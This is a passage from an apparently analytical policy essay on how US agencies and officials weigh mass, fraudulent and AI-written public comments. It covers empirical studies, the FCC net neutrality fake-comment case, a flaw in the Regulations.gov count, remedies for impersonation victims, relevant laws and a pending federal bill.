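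Cynthia Farina, Mary Newhart and Josiah Heidt argue more narrowly that agencies should not treat all preferences alike, because some are better informed and more carefully considered than others. They also worry about the groups that organise comment campaigns. Walls (2014), in *Comments on "Rulemaking vs. Democracy"*, found their analysis a strong basis for valuing some public input more highly than other input. On this view, someone who sent a prepared letter has told the agency less than someone who read the proposal.

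Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, is the best-known defender of mass comments. In *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (2011), she argued that Congress leaves agencies to decide many questions that expertise cannot answer. Scientists can estimate how many people a drug will harm, but they cannot determine how safe it must be before anyone may sell it. Economists cannot determine how much risk an unsophisticated borrower should have to bear. She quotes Elena Kagan, who wrote as a law professor that agency officials have "neither democratic warrant nor special competence" to make such judgements.

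Elections reveal little about what the public thinks of particular regulations, because few regulatory questions come up in a campaign and voters choose between only a few candidates. Comments on a specific proposal are more precise, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets people submit "views" as well as data. In The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021), Mendelson gives the example of a 2010 disability rule, which raised the question of how much a nearby accessible toilet matters to the dignity of wheelchair users. She adds that borrowed wording is no reason to dismiss a letter, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs.

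Mendelson's argument shows that views are relevant, but not that a count of comments measures the public's views. Commenters are self-selected, and the Washington State sign-ins were far more hostile to the income tax than voters were nine months later. Mendelson does not claim otherwise. She writes that nobody thinks rulemaking could be a plebiscite, and that agencies must filter out false and bot comments.

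*Should Mass Comments Count?* (2013), a reply to Farina, Newhart and Heidt, argues that a large number of comments should prompt the agency to investigate, because it may point to a group the agency has overlooked, strong resistance or a widespread misunderstanding. It also argues that an agency that does not intend to consider such comments should say so openly.

The Transportation Department did something like this under President Clinton. Many people wrote to ask for switches that would let them turn off their airbags, mostly because of unfounded fears about the danger. The letters led the department to look into the issue and convene focus groups, but it concluded that a public information campaign would serve safety better and did not allow widespread deactivation.

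Treating the number of submissions only as a reason to investigate also limits what a fraudulent campaign can gain. A sponsor has good reason to fake 10,000 letters if they can change a decision, but less if they can only prompt a closer look, which may reveal the fraud. A sponsor who wants delay could still benefit, because investigations take time. Before convening any focus groups, an agency can guard against this by asking a sample of the named people whether they wrote the letters.

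### What agency officials say they weigh

The best evidence of agency practice is a survey GAO published in 2020. GAO sent questionnaires to 52 program offices, the units that write rules, in ten agencies that had received many comments from 2013 to 2017. All 52 replied, rating how important several features of comments were to their analysis on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" important.

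One office answered for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and Regulatory Report's *GAO report* (2020) sets out its ratings:

| Feature | Importance to the Bureau's analysis |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a comment is substantive | Extremely |
| Whether a comment is unique | Moderately |
| How many comments raise a particular issue | Moderately |
| How many comments favour or oppose the rule | Slightly |

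Offices within the same agency agreed much more about substance than about numbers. In eight of the ten agencies, every office gave the same importance rating to whether a comment was substantive. Every office gave the same rating to the number of comments for or against in only four agencies, and two of those had just one office. When GAO asked the Food and Drug Administration's ten offices how important the number of comments on a particular issue was, their answers covered the whole scale. Three said not at all important, three slightly, two moderately, one very and one extremely important.

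It makes sense to give more weight to the number of comments that raise a particular issue than to the totals for and against a rule. One agency told GAO that this number could help it spot drafting or compliance problems. If 3,000 small firms ask whether a reporting form applies to them, the form is probably unclear, whatever the firms think of the rule.

Forty-nine of the 52 offices said that comments had led to substantive changes in at least some final rules, and 24 of those said this was true of most or all of their rules. The officials were describing their own work and know they are legally expected to care about substance, so some may have understated how much attention they pay to the number of comments.

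### Whether rules change when many people write

An agency can disregard even a nearly unanimous docket. In 2003 the FCC proposed to let companies own more broadcasters in a single market. Mendelson reports that the agency received over a million comments, 99.9 percent of them opposed, and kept its position. Halpern (2014), however, wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy* that mass comments do influence agencies. He cited work by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who built an algorithm called RegRank to study the question. But when a rule moves in the direction of the comments, the agency could be responding to the number of letters or to what they said.

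The most detailed recent study is of the Environmental Protection Agency. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, looked at individual requirements instead of whole rules, because commenters usually want a particular deadline, limit or exemption changed. They worked as follows:

1. They chose 36 rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, partly at random and partly for the attention they had attracted, with 70,075 usable comments.
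2. Software, including a language model, extracted each binding requirement from the proposed and final rules. Twenty-nine of the rulemakings yielded 12,243 proposed requirements.
3. The model decided which requirements each comment addressed, and whether it supported or opposed them.
4. The researchers compared the proposed and final wording to see whether the agency had kept, edited, modified or dropped each requirement.

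To check the model's matches, they judged 100 pairs of comments and requirements without seeing its answers, and their judgements agreed closely with the model's.

| Proposed requirements | Number | Share the EPA revised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addressed by five or more comments | 168 | 69.0% |
| Addressed by fewer or none | 12,075 | 51.5% |
| Addressed by at least one opposing comment | 212 | 62.3% |
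| Addressed by at least one supporting comment | 312 | 68.3% |

Much of the 17.5-point gap between the first two rows may come from differences between rules rather than responsiveness to volume. Controversial rules attract more comments and may also change more for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily addressed ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). Since a value of 1 would mean no difference, the data fit anything from a slight negative association to a strong positive one.

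The direction of the comments made no clear difference either. The six-point gap between opposed and supported requirements could easily be chance, and some requirements belong to both groups. If the EPA had been counting votes, we would expect it to have revised the opposed requirements more often. But the study did not record whether a revision gave commenters what they wanted, so making a deadline stricter counts the same as making it looser.

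Form letters did not explain the results. About a third of the comments that addressed a requirement belonged to groups of nearly identical letters. When Fan and Yao counted each group once, the gap widened from 17.5 to 21 points. Repeating the same letter therefore seems to add little, at least in this sample.

The study covers only one way that numbers might matter. Of the 70,075 comments, 6,513 addressed a specific requirement. The rest, such as letters opposing the whole rule, could not affect these results, though they might have influenced whether the EPA went ahead at all. Most comments the agency received over the period arrived only as attachments, and the researchers recovered just 1,634 of those.

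At least 89 percent of the revisions in the sample affected requirements that no matched comment had addressed. Meetings with officials, White House review, lawsuits and reconsideration by the agency itself can all change a rule, but Fan and Yao could not observe any of these. They also summarise a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love (2026), which found that agencies made no responsive change to the text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited comments. An older study by Jason and Susan Yackee found that business commenters influenced final rules and other commenters did not. These findings give a sponsor little reason to think that a large number of letters will persuade a federal agency's staff.

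### Why elected officials are more exposed

Elected officials have better reasons than agencies to care about the number of submissions, which makes them easier to mislead. An agency has to defend a rule with facts and legal arguments that a court can review, but a legislator can vote against a bill simply because constituents dislike it. Mendelson writes in The Regulatory Review that one benefit of comments is that they can inform elected officials who lack any systematic way of learning what the public thinks about an issue. Without that information, an official who receives 500 false letters has little to compare them with.

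The South Coast air district's board makes regulations, but many of its members hold local elected office, and some explained their votes on the gas appliance rules by pointing to concerned citizens. They could have read all of their staff's technical analysis and still worried about the emails. Telling such members that a comment is not a vote does not help much, because they also face voters in local elections.

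Agency heads can also cite a large total to justify a decision they have already made, as the broadband industry's organisers hoped they would in 2017.

An elected board that wants to know what residents think should survey a random sample of them. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points if most of those chosen reply. The board can't calculate a margin of error for 20,000 emails, because it doesn't know what led people to write or whether the named senders wrote the emails.

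### The FCC's repeal in court

Millions of false comments did not delay the repeal of net neutrality. The FCC's final order, released on 4 January 2018, included a new section answering Commissioner Rosenworcel, who had asked for a delay because of the evidence of fraud. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *FCC Internet Freedom Order* (2018), the order concluded that the agency could discount suspicious comments because they were not substantive. Decker's *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal* quotes the order's statement that the Commission "did not rely" on these comments.

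Internet companies, non-profits and states challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court's decision in *Mozilla v FCC* (2019) upheld most of the repeal and did not treat the corrupted docket as a defect. The opinion's section on procedure addresses two other objections. A media group wanted the FCC to add consumer complaints to the record, and a trade association wanted it to use confidential papers from merger reviews. The court rejected both, citing the agency's broad discretion over its own procedures.

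The court did strike down the FCC's attempt to bar states from making their own rules. It also sent the order back because the agency had not properly addressed public safety, access to utility poles and the Lifeline subsidy for low-income customers. An agency can lose part of its rule over specific omissions like these, even when the number of comments against the rule has no legal effect.

The judges did not decide whether fake comments could corrupt a docket so badly that a rule should be struck down, so their ruling does not amount to approval of such comments. In April 2020 Lorna Schofield, a federal judge, came close to saying that they could when she ordered the FCC to release records about the comments. She wrote that the process has failed "if genuine public comment is drowned out by a fraudulent facsimile", according to Common Dreams (2020). But that was a public records case, so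 her remark had no effect on the repeal. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* reported in 2022 that nobody had found such comments to violate federal law.

An agency can follow the FCC's approach only if it did not rely on the false comments and none of them raised a point it needed to answer. That was plausible for the short or repetitive comments of 2017, but it would be harder to show for detailed letters that all differ.

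### One docket under three rules

An invented docket shows what each way of counting does. Suppose an agency proposes to close a bay to crab fishing from March to May, because whales get caught in the ropes. It receives 15,301 comments:

| Who sent them | Comments | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of a wildlife charity, all using its letter | 6,000 | For |
| A contractor for a seafood company, using strangers' names and a language model that rewrote every letter | 9,000 | Against |
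| Residents writing their own letters | 300 | 120 for, 180 against |
| A crab skipper who attached 12 years of logbooks | 1 | Against |

The skipper's logbooks suggest that the whales leave the bay by the end of March, so a one-month closure might be enough. Together, the commenters make eight different points, three for the closure and five against. Staff do not know that the contractor's letters are false.

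| Rule | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw count | 6,120 | 9,181 |
| One per group of matching letters | 121 | 9,181 |
| Arguments only | 3 points | 5 points |
| What an all-knowing official would count | 6,120 | 181 |

**Raw count.** Sixty percent of the comments oppose the closure, although 97 percent of the real ones support it. Anyone with a list of names can manipulate the total. At the 50 cents a comment that the broadband industry paid in 2017, the contractor's letters would cost $4,500. The Technology Policy Institute found that people had filed different letters from the same email addresses in the FCC's 2014 docket, and that many of the mailing addresses were fictional. Honest campaigns also distort the total, since it depends on how many members a group has and how well it reaches them. The skipper's comment has almost no effect under this rule because it is one of 15,301.

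**One per group.** This rule gives a worse answer here than the raw count, although it is meant to neutralise campaigns. Software reduces the charity's 6,000 honest copies to one, while the contractor's 9,000 letters share no wording and all count. Opposition rises to 99 percent. If the contractor had sent plain copies, the result would have been 121 to 182. The rule therefore rewards rewording and gives the charity a reason to supply its members with rewriting software too, which would make the next docket harder to read.

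Grouping by meaning would catch the contractor's letters, but it would also catch the residents' own letters about lost income. Either way, counting each group of letters once ignores how many people support a shared letter. How much that matters depends partly on who runs mass campaigns. *Public Pressure* examines whether these campaigns are a way for wealthy groups to create an impression of public support or a way for groups with fewer resources to widen a conflict. If they mostly serve groups with fewer resources, the rule most disadvantages the people who have the fewest other ways to be heard.

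Under an **arguments-only** rule, the agency answers eight points and ignores all the totals. The 9,000 false letters add at most one point, and the skipper's logbooks get the attention they deserve. This rule fits the agency's legal duty best. But the agency also has to decide how much income fishing families should lose to save a whale, and it can't settle that from logbooks. The rule gives no weight to the 6,000 people who care about that question but have nothing to add to the charity's letter. It also favours commenters who can find the clause that affects them and propose an alternative. Fan and Yao suspect that much of the inequality in rulemaking begins with differences in that ability, before the agency has read anything.

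Officials can use the list of arguments to decide what to answer and the totals to decide what to investigate. In this docket, the staff could ask a random sample of the people named on each side whether they had authorised their letters. After the answers exposed the contractor's letters, the 6,000 authorised letters would still show that many people care about the whales, though not that most of the public does. The agency might then hold a hearing in the harbour town, home to the families the closure would hurt.

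A sponsor can also game the arguments-only rule by supplying more arguments. The contractor could have told the model to write 9,000 letters containing 2,000 different technical claims.

### The cost of answering AI-written technical comments

An agency must answer a significant point whether a person or a machine wrote it. A claim is significant if the proposal would have to change were the claim true, so even a false claim can be significant. If a model invents a report that a new type of crab trap fails in cold water, staff cannot dismiss it until they find that it is false or would make no difference to the proposal.

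Identical letters add little to the work of analysing and answering comments. Once software has grouped 50,000 of them, staff analyse one and write one response. If every letter makes a different claim, the work grows with the number of letters.

Suppose a company that wants to delay a rule files 2,000 comments, each with a different technical claim (all figures here are invented). Staff need 15 minutes to read each comment and decide whether its claim would matter if true. One in ten claims would matter, and each of those takes eight hours to check and one hour to answer. For *N* different claims, the total staff time is *N* × [*t* + *q*(*c* + *r*)] hours, where *t* is the time to read and assess a claim, *q* is the share that would matter, and *c* and *r* are the times to check and answer one of those.

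| Campaign | Reading | Checking | Answering | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 copies of one letter with a claim that would matter | 15 minutes | 8 hours | 1 hour | About 9 hours |
| 2,000 letters with different claims | 500 hours | 1,600 hours | 200 hours | 2,300 hours |

The second campaign would take one employee more than a year. The sender would pay very little. Max Weiss spent under $100 on 1,001 comments in 2019, and models have become far more capable since then. None of the documented campaigns has worked this way. They sought large totals or targeted elected officials, and most of the letters made few technical claims.

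Halving the time to check a claim would save 800 hours in this example, while halving the reading time would save 250. Agencies would therefore gain more from tools that look up cited studies and test figures than from tools that estimate whether a machine wrote the text. Senders' software is improving, but so is the software staff can use for checking. A person still has to confirm the result before the agency rejects a claim, because the agency could lose its rule if a tool wrongly reports that a study does not exist.

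The law does not require an agency to investigate every claim fully. In *Mozilla v FCC*, a wireless company called NTCH complained that the FCC had not answered its comments about the rates carriers charge each other for roaming data. The court held that the FCC had no obligation to consider them, because NTCH had not shown why the issue was important enough to affect the decision. An unanswered comment matters in court only if it shows that the agency failed to consider the relevant factors. An agency can use that standard to set aside many plausible claims quickly, though someone has to understand each claim first.

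In the notice of a proposed rule, the agency can also ask commenters to attach the data behind any technical claim, which would let staff answer an unsupported claim in a sentence. When an important claim arrives without data, staff can write to the commenter and ask for test results or the name of a site. A real engineer can usually supply them, even if a chatbot helped write the letter.

Staff should rank the remaining claims by how much of the rule would have to change if they were true, and check the highest-ranked first. If staff checked claims in order of arrival, a sponsor could bury a real engineer's report under hundreds of trivial claims filed the day before. Checking only a random sample would be worse, because a court could overturn the rule over a single sound objection that the sample missed.

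## Publishing counts, correcting the record and pursuing those responsible

The public sees the total number of submissions, and reporters, legislators and lobbyists repeat it, however much weight officials give it. Until September 2026, anyone could change the total on the main federal comment site.

### A counter open to anyone

When people attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the form asked whether the file held comments from more than one person or entity. Those who ticked "yes" could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the docket's public total of comments received. A charity could therefore upload 4,000 letters in one file and have all of them counted, but the site did not check the number against the file.

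Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket about wilderness. On the morning of 16 July 2026, the docket's total was 310. They attached a file and declared that it represented 999,999 entities. The next day the total was more than a million, with 301 comments posted.

They had become suspicious because of a far more prominent docket, on a proposal by the White House Office of Management and Budget to give political appointees more power over which research the government funds. McKenzie (2026), a science policy reporter for the American Institute of Physics, gave a total of 496,769 comments at the close of the comment period, with just over 50,000 posted. Many news outlets rounded the total to 500,000. To learn how the site calculated it, a reporter would have had to find the right question on the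 FAQ page.

Haddad and Marcum first guessed that the true number of comments was close to the 50,000 already posted. By October OMB had posted 164,654, which was about three times their guess but only about a third of the published total.

The number of comments posted is not an exact count of those received either. In August, STAT's *Comments on OMB research rule mysteriously removed from federal website* (2026) reported that comments had disappeared from the docket. Stuart Shapiro, a former OMB official who is now a dean at Rutgers University, said that whether they were on the site had no legal implication and that there was no reason to remove them. An agency may sometimes have a good reason to remove a comment, such as the commenter's request, but without a published log of removals the public cannot tell whether it did.

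GSA removed the question from the form on 4 September. Six days later it relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones. Marcum and Haddad worked out the dates by comparing copies of the site's code saved by the Internet Archive. They do not know whether their test prompted the change.

GSA did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad randomly sampled 300 proposed rules whose comment periods closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. For most, the number of comments received was close to the number posted, but a few had gaps that are hard to explain. The table shows some of the largest gaps they found, in the sample and elsewhere.

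| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilderness lands (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mainly the test entry of 999,999 |
| OMB grants rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | Probably inflated entries |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably an inflated entry |
| Copyright Office royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 | Probably inflated entries |
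| EPA rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | Mass campaigns, with one letter posted for each |

A sponsor trying to influence opinion is unlikely to choose an aircraft maintenance order, so that entry may have been a prank or a mistake. The EPA's gap probably has a legitimate explanation, because its comment period was still open after the fix and the agency had posted 47 letters that each represented a campaign.

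Subtracting test entries would not correct every total. Removing the test entry from the wilderness docket leaves 37,744 comments, more than eight times the number posted, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those are real. GSA could at least put a warning beside the totals of dockets that closed before the fix.

The fix also has a drawback. In a reply under the July post, a reader, apparently Judge-Lord, expected organisations that could no longer get credit for a bulk upload to send their members to the site one by one, which would make commenting harder and dockets messier. The reader also described an audit of every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, which found that none of the inflated numbers came from a legitimate organisation. The reader thought it would be better to accept bulk uploads only from organisations that identify themselves,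 for example with a tax ID.

This is a good argument for keeping the information, but not for adding it to the total. GSA could ask organisations how many people a file represents and show that number separately, labelled as the sender's own figure.

### How agencies post copies

In 2019, GAO noticed that some totals on Regulations.gov did not match what agencies had received, so it left them out of its report. The ten agencies it examined counted comments differently. The Labor Department would count a letter with 1,000 signatures as one comment, while the EPA would count it as 1,000.

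Agencies also posted copies in ways that could mislead anyone who analysed the public files:

- The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services entered more than 37,000 copies of one letter separately, each with its sender's name in the title. But the attached file was always the same person's letter, and the agency had not kept any changes that the other senders made.
- The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division posted almost 18,000 letters under one person's name, in ten attachments. A reader had to open all ten to find the other names.
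- For one campaign, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau posted a sample letter that identified its sender only by an illegible signature.
- The SEC posted one example of each letter with the number received, and counted a copy separately if its sender had added a new argument.

The EPA posted duplicate letters differently even within a single docket, which had more than 350 sets of them and over 4.3 million comments. Of the 198 sets that arrived by email, the EPA posted 45 in full and a sample from each of the other 153. It posted every letter when a group combined them into one document, but only one letter and a tally when supporters emailed separately. EPA staff needed about 55 hours to prepare a summary of these campaigns for GAO.

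None of this broke the law, which requires agencies to post comments online only "to the extent practicable". GAO objected that the agencies did not explain their practices clearly, which could mislead readers about who had commented and how many people had. Its eight recommendations all concerned telling the public how agencies post comments and identity information, and the agencies generally agreed with them.

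### What an honest count reports

An honest count states what it is counting. Suppose an agency receives one petition signed by 5,000 union members, 8,000 emailed copies of a charity's letter and 3,999 individual letters (all figures here are invented). It could publish this:

| Item | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Submissions received | 12,000 |
| People named on them | 16,999 |
| Different texts, after grouping copies | 4,001 |
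| Submissions posted | 3,702 |
| Copies represented by a posted sample | 7,999 |
| Submissions withheld, with reasons | 299 |
| People asked whether they had authorised their comment | 300 |
| Replies | 180: 171 yes, 6 no, 3 unsure |

The submissions posted, represented and withheld add up to the 12,000 received. If GSA required agencies to publish those three figures, a false entry of 999,999 would immediately show up as an unexplained gap. The last two rows let readers judge how far to trust the names. The agency could add totals for and against, as long as it explains that commenters are self-selected and do not represent the public.

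Outsiders have shown that part of this is practical even for a large docket. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analysed about 51,000 comments posted on the grants proposal by 9 July. About 94 percent opposed the proposal. Form letters from 210 campaigns made up about 16 percent of all the comments, including about one in eight opposing comments and nearly nine in ten supporting ones.

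An official learns far more from this than from "500,000 comments", although the analysts could not know how many people had authorised the comments. The title also overstates what self-selected comments can show.

### What happens to people whose names were used

After the 2017 net neutrality docket, the FCC sent 32 letters inviting victims of impersonation to file their own comments. The industry's contractors had filed 8.5 million comments in real people's names. FCC officials told GAO that they had directed people who complained to enter the complaint as a new comment, and had left the false comment on the public file.

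GAO found five agencies with written guidance on false identity and five without. The approaches differed widely:

| Agency | What happens to the false comment | What the victim can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor Department | Staff remove the name and keep the text posted as anonymous | Report it |
| EPA | Staff may withhold it if they confirm the impersonation, and otherwise leave it posted | File a second comment if staff cannot confirm |
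| SEC | Staff may remove the name, or withhold the comment if they confirm the impersonation | Usually, file a correction |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (draft guidance) | Staff may remove the name, or withhold the comment if they confirm the impersonation | Report it |
| FCC, in the 2017 docket | It stayed as it was | File the complaint as a new comment |

The Labor Department's approach is the best of these because it stops the false use of the name and keeps any argument the agency has to answer. But GAO noted that the guidance does not explain how staff should decide that a comment is false.

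One option in the guidance GAO reviewed is to confirm authorship by emailing the address on the comment, but this fails if an impersonator supplied their own mailbox. Staff also have to consider false complaints, because someone could pose as an opponent and ask the agency to take down the opponent's comment.

The Administrative Conference advised agencies in 2021 to let people report comments falsely filed in their names, even after the comment period, and ask for their removal or for the name to come off. An agency could do this as follows:

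1. Publish the names in searchable form, with a private complaint form beside them. The victim should not have to create another public record.
2. Hide the disputed name as soon as a complaint arrives, and leave the text in place.
3. Check the complainant through a phone number or address that did not come from the comment.
4. If the complaint is true, replace the name with a note that the named person did not send or authorise the comment. Keep the original in an internal file as evidence.
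5. Find out which other comments came from the same source, and ask a sample of the people named on them.
6. Correct the published count and tell the officials who will make the decision.

Of the steps, the fifth helps other victims most, because they may never search for their own names. It also helps investigators by turning a complaint about one comment into a lead on the whole batch.

Others have filled some of these gaps. New York's Attorney General set up a site where people could search the FCC's comments for their names and file a complaint. In California, campaigners used public records to build a similar search tool for the gas appliance emails, according to *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, a press release reprinted by CleanTechnica. But victims have to know about these tools to use them, and complaints collected by a group that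 campaigned for the rules are not a random sample.

### Laws that may apply

The broadest federal law on the subject is the false-statement statute, section 1001 of the criminal code. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison. A person who signs a comment with a stranger's name makes a false claim about who sent it. If that breaks section 1001, using a real person's name may also be an offence under a federal identity-theft law.

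A statement is material if it had a natural tendency to influence a decision or was capable of influencing it. Agencies have made materiality harder to prove by insisting that names and totals do not matter to them, and a defence lawyer could quote the FCC's testimony to the Senate or its net neutrality order. That should not end the case, since the statement only needs to have been capable of influencing officials. But the defence is stronger for a one-line comment than for one whose author claims to have run a dialysis clinic for 20 years.

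Section 1001 will seldom help with the recent campaigns because most of them targeted state and local officials, so state laws matter more there. New York's Attorney General can sue businesses over repeated fraud or illegality without bringing a criminal case, and the settlements with the lead generators came from that kind of civil enforcement.

California law makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, and victims can also sue. The law does not cover invented names, so it would not have applied to the student who used them to file 7.7 million comments on net neutrality. A contractor could also argue that the purpose was to persuade a board, not to harm or defraud anyone.

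California's unfair competition law may be more useful. The Attorney General and district attorneys can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful or deceptive business practice. If a company sent 1,000 unauthorised emails and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 million, but investigators would have to prove who sent each email and that the person named in it had not agreed.

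### California's bot disclosure law

California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, seems to be the state law closest to the problem, but it probably does not apply. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California online about the bot's artificial identity, but only when the deception is meant to encourage a commercial sale or influence a vote in an election. Neither an air quality board's vote nor a legislature's vote on a tax is an election.

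The definition of a bot is another obstacle, because it covers only automated online accounts whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person. A platform that sends a letter for a supporter who clicked "approve" is unlikely to qualify, and a person who pastes a chatbot's letter into a form certainly does not. "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website or application, which may exclude private emails to officials. Anyone who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

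An extension of the law to comments on regulations would be simple to draft but would not address the main harm. The gas appliance emails would still have been unauthorised if each had disclosed that software wrote it, so deterring impersonation requires a law about consent.

### The 2026 calls for investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate the gas appliance campaign. They wanted to know who had paid for it, whose names it had used without consent, and whether it had broken laws on consumer protection, identity fraud or public participation. In March, CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign* (2026) reported a similar call to investigate the emails to Bay Area regulators.

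Twenty-two state and local elected officials then added their names, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Their letter covered both campaigns and also went to the district attorneys of San Francisco, Alameda County and Santa Clara County. The Sierra Club, which sent the letter, described more than 20,000 comments as AI-generated, but the published evidence does not establish that they were.

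Takemura reported in early 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. This is weak evidence that nothing was happening, because prosecutors often keep the early stages of an inquiry secret. A long wait would also be normal, since the New York and Texas inquiries into earlier campaigns each lasted more than a year.

### Why sponsors usually escape

Most of the laws that carry serious penalties require proof of knowledge, which New York's investigators could not establish for the broadband industry's organisers. Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that this requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A sponsor who merely failed to ask how a vendor found 1.5 million supporters may not meet that test.

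A long chain of contractors makes it even harder to prove what the sponsor knew. Investigators may also struggle to identify the sponsor, because federal lobbying law does not require organisations to report what they spend on urging the public to contact officials.

The harm to each victim is also small, which gives a busy prosecutor little reason to open a case. Someone who finds their name on a fake letter about water heaters has usually lost no money. The harm to the decision may be large, but no particular person bears it.

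Delay also helps the sponsor. New York's Attorney General published her findings more than three years after the FCC repealed the net neutrality rules. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring such a case, so by then they had little more than a year left to act on comments filed in the summer of 2017.

Agencies could make sponsors easier to hold responsible by changing what sponsors certify. The certification for GSA's old bulk channel covered only what an organisation knew. GSA could instead ask an organisation to certify that it had contacted a random sample of 200 of the people named in its submission, and to attach the results. An organisation that had not done so would know its statement was false when it signed. The check would take an honest campaign a few hours, and responsibility for it would be much harder to pass down a chain of contractors.

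Contracts that pay for each comment reward vendors for inventing supporters. Sponsors could protect themselves by withholding part of the fee until an independent check confirms that a sample of the named supporters agreed to the text.

### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Congress has worked on this subject since 2024 without passing a law. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the first Comment Integrity and Management Act that year. The bill initially had support from both parties, and the House Oversight Committee's *118th Full Committee Voting Sheet Vote 4* (2024) records several Democrats in favour, including Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat. The House passed the bill by voice vote on 6 May 2024, as LegiScan's *US HB7528* (2024) shows. A Senate committee approved an amended version and placed it on the calendar on 17 December, but the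 full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Higgins introduced a new version, H.R. 9643, on 13 July 2026. James Comer, the committee's chairman, offered a substitute text at the committee's meeting on 22 July. The two differ on how agencies post copies, as a comparison of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) shows:

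| Provision | As introduced | Comer's substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agencies verify, as far as possible, that a human is submitting each electronic comment | Yes | Yes |
| Agencies label mass comments | Yes | Yes |
| Agencies may post one sample of a mass comment | Yes | No |
| Agencies that post one sample must state how many submissions it stands for | Yes | No |
| OMB issues guidance within 240 days | Yes | Yes |
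| Each agency sets a policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year | Yes | Yes |
| GAO reports on computer-generated comments within two years | Yes | Yes |

Agencies would also have 18 months to update their websites. Both texts state that they do not affect how agencies consider mass comments, and describe such comments as a vital part of the process.

Comer's substitute is worse for anyone who wants an accurate count. Existing law requires publication only as far as practicable, so some agencies already post just one sample letter from a mass campaign. The substitute does not clearly forbid this, but it no longer requires agencies to say how many letters the sample represents. A reader could then see that a letter belonged to a mass campaign without learning whether 50 or 50,000 people had sent it.

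The bill also does not specify what an agency should do with a comment that fails the human check, or whether an organisation's upload of its members' letters counts as a submission by a human. A CAPTCHA would probably satisfy the requirement, although it does not check commenters' names.

The bill's definition of a computer-generated comment is a modest improvement on the Administrative Conference's because it covers only comments whose substance software "primarily" generated. It would exclude a comment from a nurse who had a chatbot tidy up her own notes. Officials would still have trouble telling whether a finished letter meets the definition, but the bill requires them only to have a policy, not to label comments as computer-generated.

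The bill contains no penalties and no rules on falsely attributed comments, the type that does the most direct harm to the people involved. It gives victims no right to have their names removed and does not require disclosure of who paid for a campaign. Its checks apply only to electronic comments on federal rules.

The committee approved the amended bill by 24 votes to 19. Higgins said in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that he had changed the text to meet the minority's concerns, but only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it, according to Legis1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists that vote as the latest action. The bill will lapse, as the 2024 version did, unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

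Even if Congress acted, state and local bodies, where the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 took place, would still depend on state law. New York's Attorney General recommended in 2021 that lawmakers strengthen the laws against deceptive and unauthorised comments to government. A state law could require anyone who sends messages to officials in other people's names to keep a record of what each person saw and approved, and to produce it when an official asks. This requirement would have let Southern California's air district check all 20,000 emails without waiting for five people to answer.

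## Consulting the public on AI policy

Recent consultations on AI policy are a good test of whether open comment still informs officials. They attract companies with technical knowledge, people who fear for their livelihoods, and advocacy groups with opposing aims. An unusual problem is that some of the largest commenters make the software that people use to write, sort and summarise comments.

### The White House's AI Action Plan

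In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas from 6 February to 15 March. When it published the responses in April, the White House (2025) said that their "huge volume" reflected the public's deep interest in AI. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses. That figure includes only those the office considered relevant to the request, so the total received may be higher.

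A later NITRD request about a national plan for AI research drew 333 responses. The two requests covered overlapping subjects, so publicity and organised campaigns probably explain much of the thirtyfold difference.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort all 10,068 responses:

| Group | Responses |
| --- | --- |
| Large technology companies | 16 |
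| Other technology companies and venture capital firms | 249 |
| "Civil society" | 9,318 |
| Discarded as unserious, off-topic or too vague | 485 |

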